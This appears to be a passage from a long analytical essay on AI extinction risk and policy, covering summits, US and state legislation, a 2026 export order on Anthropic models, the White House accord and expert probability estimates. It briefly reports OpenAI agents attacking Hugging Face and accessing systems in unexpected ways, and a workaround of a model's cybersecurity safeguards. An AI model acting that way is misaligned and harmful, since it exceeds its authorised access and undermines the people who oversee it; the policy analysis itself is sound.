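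The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the summit's purpose as finding the next steps for safely developing frontier AI (the most capable general models). These steps included a scientific report on the risks, led by Yoshua Bengio, and cooperation on testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as participants in the testing, but not China.

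President Biden had gone further on 30 October with an executive order that required companies training the largest models to tell the government about them and share the results of safety tests. It named weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that evade human control as risks. Biden based the reporting duty, which was mostly paperwork, on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents unusual power over industry. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had grown more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI villain. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

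Kayser-Bril notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in September 2023 and praised voluntary American rules seconds later. He sees this as a sign that the industry's strategy was working. Yet the EU's AI Act, a binding law passed in 2024, repeats Bletchley's phrase about "unintended issues of control" almost word for word in its preamble. The act's extra duties for the most powerful models include assessing and reducing large-scale risks and reporting serious incidents.

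### What local officials thought

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023, drawn at random from a national list of American county, city and township governments' elected members. ChatGPT and the pause letter came out between the two rounds, and the extinction statement appeared during the second.

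Across both rounds, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance, 69% expected more misinformation and 56% thought it would make war between great powers more likely. The reported questions did not cover extinction or loss of control. About 64% wanted government to regulate AI. The most popular specific policies were stricter data privacy (80%) and retraining for workers at risk from automation (76%). But 54% did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI.

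Officials' support for regulating AI rose significantly between 2022 and 2023, while their expectations of what AI would do did not measurably change. They may have begun to think about AI more often, or heard respected people call for rules. The researchers cannot separate these explanations, and each survey round questioned a different sample. They also describe a much larger rise among Republicans, a majority of whom supported regulation by 2023, but they found no reliable difference between the parties' changes in their statistical model.

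The survey shows that in the months after ChatGPT's release, many officials wanted to regulate AI for reasons that had little to do with catastrophe. It is too old to show what officials think now.

### California's veto and the law that followed

SB 1047, a bill California's legislature passed in August 2024, dealt almost entirely with catastrophe. Its "critical harms" included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or caused at least $500 million in damage. They also included comparable harm caused by a model acting with little human oversight. Developers of the largest models would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down completely and pay for yearly outside audits.

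Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He feared it would give the public "a false sense of security". He rejected what Joel Best would call the conclusion of the claim, but accepted its grounds, writing that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

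Earlier that month, Newsom had said the bill could have a "chilling effect", as the companies lobbying against it also argued. The record does not show whether they persuaded him or he already agreed. He then asked several experts to help design better rules, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed the bill.

The experts' report of June 2025 favoured openness, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Newsom signed SB 53 that September, exactly a year after the veto. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Large developers must publish how they manage such risks and report serious incidents to the state, which can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. These duties are much lighter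 than those in SB 1047, which would have required audits and a shutdown capability. Of the measures governments adopted, SB 53 has the clearest link to expert advice.

Illinois added audits in its own law, which the law firm Morrison Foerster covered in July 2026 in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI". Without an audit, the public relies largely on a company to say whether it is following its safety plan, unless an employee speaks up.

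### Paris, and a new name in London

The third summit in the Bletchley series, which its French hosts called the AI Action Summit, took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. President Emmanuel Macron promoted €109 billion of investment in French AI. The non-binding final statement covered jobs, the environment and access to AI.

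About 60 countries signed the statement, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government thought the text too weak on danger, complaining that it did not deal adequately with national security or give enough practical detail on global governance.

The scientific report commissioned at Bletchley had come out less than two weeks earlier. Its authors disagreed about how likely a loss of control was, but did not conclude that the danger had passed. The change of emphasis in Paris therefore owed more to politics and commercial competition than to any new finding that AI was safer.

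On 14 February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The announcement contained little about loss of control. The government gave up work on bias, a present harm, and kept work on several catastrophic ones, which is some evidence for critics who fear that the two kinds of work compete. The change was smaller in practice. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change, and its staff went on to document models acting without authorisation.

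### The order that took two models offline

The best candidate for an exceptional measure is a private letter that the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic on 12 June 2026. The letter required permission before any foreign national, anywhere, could use the company's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. This included foreigners living in the United States, among them members of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality.

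National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the export controls on these models the first known American use of such controls on a particular frontier model for national security. The government was concerned about a way around the safeguards that stopped Fable 5 from helping with certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), the government said a trusted partner had discovered the workaround, and CNN identified the partner as Amazon.

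Anthropic replied that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow weakness, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Two days earlier, the company had called for the government to have the power, under fair, fact-based rules, to block models with unacceptable risks.

The procedure was unusual because officials withdrew a product from hundreds of millions of people by private letter, without publishing their evidence. The order is less clearly linked to fear of catastrophe. A devastating cyberattack would be a catastrophic misuse of AI, but a rule aimed at foreigners suits a fear of hostile states. It would do little about a system that escaped human control, which would be just as dangerous with American users. The Commerce Department also used a power it already had, so it did not need to persuade an audience that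 the situation was an emergency. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon over another national security designation at the time, but no published document shows that the dispute influenced the order.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic pledged to address security risks and work with the government on standards for future models. Neither side explained what had changed technically. During the same weeks, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved, but objected that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

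The order was the most forceful American measure, and the government's next major step was voluntary. The most alarming evidence came after the order, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and public warnings followed in September.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes a one-page document that calls for each company to have internal controls, its own safety team, outside audits or evaluations, and a board committee to track whether it fixes problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legally enforceable duty. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference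 for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Two months later, officials and the companies set deadlines for these promises. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they met on 3 December and agreed that each company would form a safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. As of 4 December, none of these deadlines had passed. The auditors also have a reason to avoid offending the companies that hire them.

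The companies agreed to monitor their models so that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The wording fairly describes what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, so that incident probably influenced it, though the White House statement did not name the incident. At the same meeting, officials repeated their assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

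Trump also signed an order on 29 September telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their correspondence. Campaigners use "superintelligence" only for future systems, but in federal correspondence it can now mean any AI. Counting the word in government documents after that date will therefore give a wrong measure of official alarm.

### The dialogue with China

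Four days before the accord, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI. The White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their official discussions had resumed only in May, after stopping in 2024.

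In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways to test advanced models, keep human judgment in control and warn each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. These aims cover both an accidental war and a loss of control, but they place no obligations on companies.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement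 after the talks included this. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment in writing, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The United States and China continued to compete throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but said "we have to watch it". He also rejected any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle it. He could therefore support an incident channel, which places almost no burden on American companies, while opposing the international limits that Dario Amodei and others had asked for.

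### Where the binding rules came from

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026. Much of the dispute in Washington was over whether states could keep their own AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump's order of December 2025 then set up a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge those laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

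In Utah, a Republican bill would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House called the bill "unfixable" in a February 2026 letter to the state Senate's majority leader, and that the bill died in the Senate. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting senator in his party's primary with 69.5% of the vote. One primary is not enough to show that voters wanted the bill, but sponsoring it evidently did not stop him from winning.

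Industry groups argue that a single national standard would be cheaper. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that it would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this estimate relies on the association's own assumptions about how quickly people would adopt AI.

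Congress has come closer to acting since the summer. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July, would apply to developers of the largest models. OpenAI had announced the break-in only two days earlier, so the incident probably did not prompt the bill. The original version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

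The midterm elections changed the prospects of both. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. She also wants wider incident reporting, and disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors, a subject central to Amodei's September essay. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. A new cross-party group in the House plans to investigate AI malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond.

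The timing of binding rules has not closely followed public concern. California passed SB 53 in 2025, when fewer Americans told YouGov they feared extinction than in April 2023. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, before either open letter. The loudest warnings came in the autumn of 2026, but the accord reached that season was voluntary. Legislation takes time, however, and Peters and Hogwood's findings would allow for a short delay between concern and legislation. The Congress that meets in January 2027 will be the first elected since the Hugging Face attack.

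Some members of Congress already want far more than audits. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Either would be the kind of exceptional measure that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde described, though Congress could adopt it by an ordinary vote. Fiefia wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but plans to reintroduce his own bill in the Utah legislature next session. The original FRONTIER Act would void much of that bill, but its stricter rules could stand under Trahan's version.

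## Is the concern proportionate to the risk?

By December 2026, American AI proposals ranged from a voluntary promise to hire an auditor to a ban on superintelligence. Whether the concern behind them is proportionate depends on three questions. The first is whether people believe a catastrophe is about as likely as the evidence suggests. The second is whether journalists, researchers and donors give the subject the attention, in time and money, that the stakes deserve. The third is whether policy suits both the probability and the stakes. The answers can differ, because a voter may have a sensible belief about extinction and hardly ever think about it, and a legislature that shares the belief may pass a law that does nothing to reduce the danger.

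### What experts and forecasters estimate

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the most widely quoted estimates, which come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Of these, 1,321 estimated how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high probabilities, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

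Some researchers answered slightly different questions. The median was again 5% for a question about the next 100 years, and 10% for one about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction by AI in general. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine, as it did in YouGov's polls. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply.

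The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict events, ran a forecasting tournament on dangers to humanity from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly short-term ones about politics and economics. The others were experts on AI and other risks. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts over four stages. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert at 3%.

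The institute could not check forecasts about 2100 for accuracy, so it rewarded participants for correctly predicting one another's forecasts. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure gave a median extinction probability of only 0.24%, but that group had just five people. Skill at predicting colleagues' forecasts may also have little to do with accuracy about 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newest estimates of catastrophe come from a panel it questioned between 19 May and 10 June 2026, a few weeks before AI agents attacked Hugging Face. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate estimates for slow and rapid progress up to 2030. In the slow case, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

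| Group and year | Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment through loss of control | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.38% |
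| AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 10% |

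These figures vary greatly with the definition of catastrophe. In 2022, AI experts thought a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity was four times as likely as one that killed nearly everyone. The figures do not show whether experts became more or less worried between 2022 and 2026, because only the later estimates depend on how fast AI improves.

### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

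*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in April and May 2023 to find out why the two groups disagreed so much. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and held video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

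Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The two sides also expect broadly similar things from AI in the next few years. The researchers looked for a question that would be settled by 2030 and bring the two sides closer together, but one of the best they found would close only about 5% of the gap. Both sides gave AI about a 90% chance of outperforming humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100.

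The concerned experts and the sceptics disagreed about what would happen after that. The concerned experts thought AI would far surpass people sooner, would more often develop goals that lead to extinction, and could kill everyone more easily than the sceptics did. They also had less faith in society's response. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Both groups saw a substantial risk over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery in that time.

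Each side also reasoned from a different starting point. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned experts started from the fact that the arrival of humans drove many less intelligent species to extinction. Neither starting point is unreasonable, which may be why so few people changed their views after 31 to 80 hours of discussion.

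The experts may know the arguments better than most AI researchers do, but they are not a random sample of people who understand AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists chose the concerned group. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Superforecasters have a different weakness in that their record comes mostly from short-range questions. By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, and that both had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters underestimated it by more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

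That error is a reason to raise the superforecasters' figure somewhat. After the tournament, superforecasters who assumed that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070 put extinction by 2100 at 1%, more than four times their ordinary estimate. But experts who made the same assumption said 6%, which suggests that much of the disagreement would remain even with faster progress.

Theory did not persuade the sceptics, but they said they would reconsider if METR or a similar group found that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The attack on Hugging Face is only partly evidence of this kind, because some of the agents ended their own runs.

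Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4. Concern can therefore reduce the risk it is measured against. If everyone decided the risk was small and stopped worrying, these participants would presumably raise their estimates again.

### Where belief is too high and where it is too low

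In the summer of 2026, 27% of American registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. If "likely" means more likely than not, these voters' estimates are far above the median AI researcher's. The average estimates are closer, since the Americans in AI Impacts' poll initially averaged 24%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%.

Some groups' estimates are much further from the researchers'. The Harvard audience that came to hear Nate Soares gave an average estimate of 50.5% before he spoke, on a question Kestin and Soares had adapted from the researchers' survey. The audience was self-selected and the wording was slightly different, but even so, it is hard to see what these people could know that would justify an estimate three times the researchers' average.

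The pattern reverses for smaller disasters, which the public considers less likely than experts do. The 2026 panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, but the median member of the public said 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. If they are right, many people worry too much about human extinction and too little about these smaller, more likely disasters.

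Some AI specialists may also worry too little. Before reading anything, 42% of the experts in Field's survey agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was "too far away to be worth worrying about". Yet even the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project expected AI to surpass people at most valuable work this century. A specialist could accept that forecast and still think today's research would be useless against such distant systems, but their distance alone does not show that research can't help.

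A national average can look about right while half the population is far too worried and the other half not worried enough. By September 2026, American liberals were much more likely than conservatives to be concerned about extinction by AI. The probability of extinction does not depend on a person's politics, so at least one group's level of concern partly reflects something other than the risk.

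### Expected deaths

Multiplying the world's population of about 8 billion by the probability of extinction gives 400 million expected deaths at a 5% chance and 8 million at a 0.1% chance.

Spread over a century, 8 million deaths is 80,000 a year, a small fraction of the roughly 1.2 million people who die on the world's roads each year. Four hundred million deaths is 4 million a year, more than three times the road deaths. Whether extinction by AI ranks above or below car crashes therefore depends on which estimate someone accepts, and serious people support both.

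The table adds some other estimates. The lowest that Hadshar lists is Fodor's, which puts the chance of extinction by 2120 at 0.0005%. The last column shows the expected number of lives saved by a law that removes one hundredth of each estimated risk.

| Probability | Whose estimate | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005% | Fodor | 40,000 | 400 |
| 0.1% | Close to the 2023 sceptics | 8 million | 80,000 |
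| 0.38% | Superforecasters, 2022 | 30 million | 300,000 |
| 5% | AI researchers, median | 400 million | 4 million |
| 16.2% | AI researchers, mean | 1.3 billion | 13 million |

The choice between the median and the mean makes a threefold difference. If each researcher's estimate deserves equal weight, the mean is right for this purpose, because the median ignores how high the high answers are. But a few careless answers of 90% can raise the mean a lot.

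The researchers' figures also include permanent disempowerment, which might leave everyone alive, so counting the whole 5% as deaths overstates the toll. But the calculation also ignores everyone who would never be born. Longtermists count those people, and since there could be vastly more than 8 billion of them, they would outweigh everything else in the table.

The sum also leaves out how much a policy could reduce the risk. A law that halved a 0.1% risk would save an expected 4 million lives, as many as a law that removed a hundredth of a 5% risk. Much of the public argument is about the size of the risk. But a government choosing between audits and a pause needs to know how much each would lower it, and estimates of that are much scarcer.

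Slowing AI would delay its benefits as well as its dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* says that rapid progress could prevent more than a million deaths from diseases that medicine cannot yet eradicate and add ten years to life expectancy.

Suppose that a pause caused a million deaths by delaying such advances. To prevent as many deaths as it caused, the pause would have to lower the chance of extinction by one in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 5% needs to believe only that the pause would remove one four-hundredth of it, while someone who puts it at 0.1% needs to believe that the pause would remove an eighth. On Fodor's estimate, the entire risk is smaller than the required reduction, so no pause could justify a million deaths. Two people who agree on how many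 deaths a pause would cause and what share of the risk it would remove can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to have one, because their estimates of the risk differ.

### A low bar for serious attention

People usually look into a possible disaster before they have a precise probability for it. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thinks scientists and journalists forget this principle because it has no slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation", and his title is meant to be one.

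Price borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who uses them to show that the amount of evidence people should demand depends on what happens if they are wrong. Emergency departments treat many people who turn out to be well for suspected heart attacks, because missing a real one is much worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts, by contrast, let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

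His main case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals on the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100.

Price suggests judging AI by the crude standard of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in every 10 million flights. A 0.1% chance of extinction is 10,000 times that rate, and even Fodor's estimate is 50 times as high. The comparison is loose, because airlines take their risk about 100,000 times a day and humanity can go extinct only once. But a single plane crash kills hundreds of people at most, so a fair standard for extinction would presumably be stricter.

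Price concludes that people who want to dismiss the danger bear a heavier burden of proof than those who want to investigate it. He criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called warnings about extinction "fearmongering". He argues that the editors needed to be almost certain that the worried scientists were wrong to justify setting the warnings aside, and he doubts they had the expertise for that.

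If a tiny chance of a huge disaster is enough to justify action, anyone can demand anything by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this objection Pascal's mugging. Price accepts that the worry is reasonable in general, but he says that in practice people have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny.

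His principle sets a low threshold for giving a risk attention, which takes few resources at first. It does not imply that a government should pause AI. Many disasters meet that threshold, so even a worried government would have to decide which to neglect. The AIxrisks project alone counted 95 paths to catastrophe.

Some sceptics accept something close to Price's view. In Field's survey, 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. One sceptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' project thought that policy should respond the same way to a 1% chance that most of humanity would die as to a 25% chance.

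### Attention and money

Up to October 2024, existential risk appeared in under 3% of news articles about AI. No formula converts expected deaths into an appropriate amount of news coverage, so the fairest comparison is with coverage of other possible catastrophes. In the 2026 panel, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. If news coverage matched those judgements, stories about an AI catastrophe would be about as common as stories about nuclear war and pandemics together. Nobody seems to have published the count needed to check this.

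Companies around the world invested about $250 billion in AI in 2024, by Stanford University's count. Foundations probably gave on the order of $100 million that year for work on catastrophic AI risk. Investment has grown a great deal since, and safety grants have grown too.

The ratio of more than a thousand to one between development and safety spending is misleading. The larger figure includes company takeovers and data centres that run ordinary products. The smaller one leaves out safety teams inside AI companies and government institutes, such as the one Britain started with £100 million. Safety and development also overlap, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. More importantly, safety needs only enough money to reduce risk by a worthwhile amount, which could be far less than $250 billion and still far more than $100 million.

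Spending on asteroids is a more useful comparison. In the mid-2020s, NASA's budget for finding and deflecting them was in the low hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroids at 0.0043%, about one-ninetieth of their figure for AI. So even people sceptical about AI risk rated it a much larger danger than asteroids, yet philanthropists were spending no more on it than NASA was spending on asteroids. This doesn't mean AI safety should get 90 times as much, because telescopes reliably find asteroids, whereas nobody knows how much a million dollars of AI research reduces the risk.

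The risk from nuclear war is closer to that from AI. Superforecasters thought nuclear war nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. Which danger deserves more money depends partly on how much worse extinction is than hundreds of millions of deaths.

The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide resources among the risks. Both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of the time of 100 new researchers. They also divided $50 billion as if nobody were yet spending anything on catastrophic risks. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was underfunded given existing spending, even though it did not deserve the largest total. This is good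 evidence that people can consider extinction by AI very unlikely and still want more work on it. However, the evidence dates from 2022, when safety funding was smaller, and people who join a tournament about existential risk may be more willing than most to spend money on it.

### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on any of these figures. They considered three ways of estimating a probability in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in July 2024. Counting past cases, as insurers do, is impossible for extinction by AI. Scientists can sometimes calculate a risk from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with orbits, but no such theory exists for AI. The third way is personal judgement, which is not a measurement even when it is expressed as a number.

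A good record on other questions is only weak evidence that a forecaster is right about AI catastrophe, because nobody can check forecasts of very rare events. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 50 independent disasters a 1% chance, there is about a 60% chance that none of them happens. If the true chance of each is only one in 10,000, it is almost certain that none happens. Seeing no disasters would be unsurprising in either case, so a forecaster could exaggerate the risk a hundredfold for years without anyone noticing.

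The surveys partly support this view. The researchers' median estimate doubled when the question mentioned loss of control. Members of the public were far less consistent. Their median estimate of the risk of human extinction fell from 5% to one in 15 million when the tournament's researchers phrased the question differently.

Bareis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the academic literature. They say speculative futures of this kind can't be proven or disproven, only judged more or less plausible. They want regulators to focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how AI is built into society today, including who owns the infrastructure.

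Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept, and that a risk estimate based on a forecaster's intuition is a poor reason. The argument is most persuasive against expensive or intrusive measures such as a ban.

Price had answered part of this two months earlier, though he was not writing about them. He says AI differs from familiar risks only in degree. No one had run large statistical trials on the *Challenger*'s seals in the cold either, and the engineers were still right to object. Risk managers regularly work with rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice and may be the wrong one.

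A governor who vetoes a safety bill has acted on a belief about the risk, whether or not he put a number on it. Unreliable estimates can also be too low. Both experts and superforecasters expected slower AI progress than occurred, but they substantially outperformed educated members of the public, so their judgement had some value, at least over three years.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that three years is much shorter than 75, and that they are not asking governments to assume the risk is zero. They prefer measures that would help whether the risk is large or small, which puts them closer to Price than their title suggests. The risk estimates are too unreliable to justify choosing one policy at 3% and another at 0.38%, but they are good enough to rule out treating extinction as impossible, unless someone can show why so many informed people are wrong.

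This suggests judging each policy across the whole range of estimates. Requiring developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, as California's SB 53 does, looks reasonable at almost any estimate in the table. It costs little, and at a 0.1% risk it would save 8,000 expected lives even if it removed only a thousandth of the danger. It might also help prevent the smaller disasters that most forecasters expect by 2050.

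A long ban on superintelligence, by contrast, could be worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe were 5% or more and countries obeyed the ban, but it would be very hard to justify near the bottom of the range. Supporters therefore have to argue both that the probability is fairly high and that a ban would work. They also have to answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that restricting who may build powerful AI would concentrate power.

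If the researchers' median estimate is roughly right, relying on the voluntary White House accord makes sense only if stronger rules would fail or do more harm than good, for example by letting a more reckless country take the lead. American officials have argued that strict rules would slow the United States in its race with China. They have said much less about how likely a catastrophe would have to be to change their minds.

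### Is it a moral panic?

Some critics see the alarm itself as the danger. In a 2024 primer for the Abundance Institute, Weiss-Blatt and colleagues list signs that a piece of writing is part of an AI technopanic, including religious language about godlike machines, repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*, and demands for sweeping controls with no mention of what they would cost. Their main examples include Eliezer Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *Time*, in which he said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and the magazine's June 2023 cover, which carried the words "The End of Humanity".

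They accept that AI can do real harm and that many of its critics are level-headed, but they worry that frightened politicians will pass rules that stop useful inventions. City Journal's *The Techlash is Silly. We Still Have to Address It* (2026) makes a similar complaint about predictions of disaster.

The point about consequences is sound, since anyone who proposes bombing data centres should say what might follow. But their signs mostly concern how people write, and a melodramatic warning can still be true. They also say existential risk gets most of the news attention, but the published counts up to October 2024 contradict this.

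The sociologists' five marks of a moral panic are a stricter test. One of them, concern, is clearly present in polls, campaigns and laws, although the share of Americans worried about extinction was no higher in spring 2026 than three years earlier.

The hostility typical of a moral panic is partly present. Politicians such as Jon Ossoff have made villains of AI executives, but much of the anger is about electricity bills, jobs and corporate power, and would exist even if nobody had heard of extinction risk. Unlike in the 1960s panic over mods and rockers, many of the people raising the alarm work for the companies under attack, and some have signed open letters asking the government to slow those companies down.

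Whether there is consensus depends on the question asked. Large majorities agree that AI could threaten humanity, but only about a third of Americans call the risk of extinction high. Experts are divided, and the political parties are increasingly divided too. This mark requires agreement that the threat is real, so agreement that it is possible is not enough.

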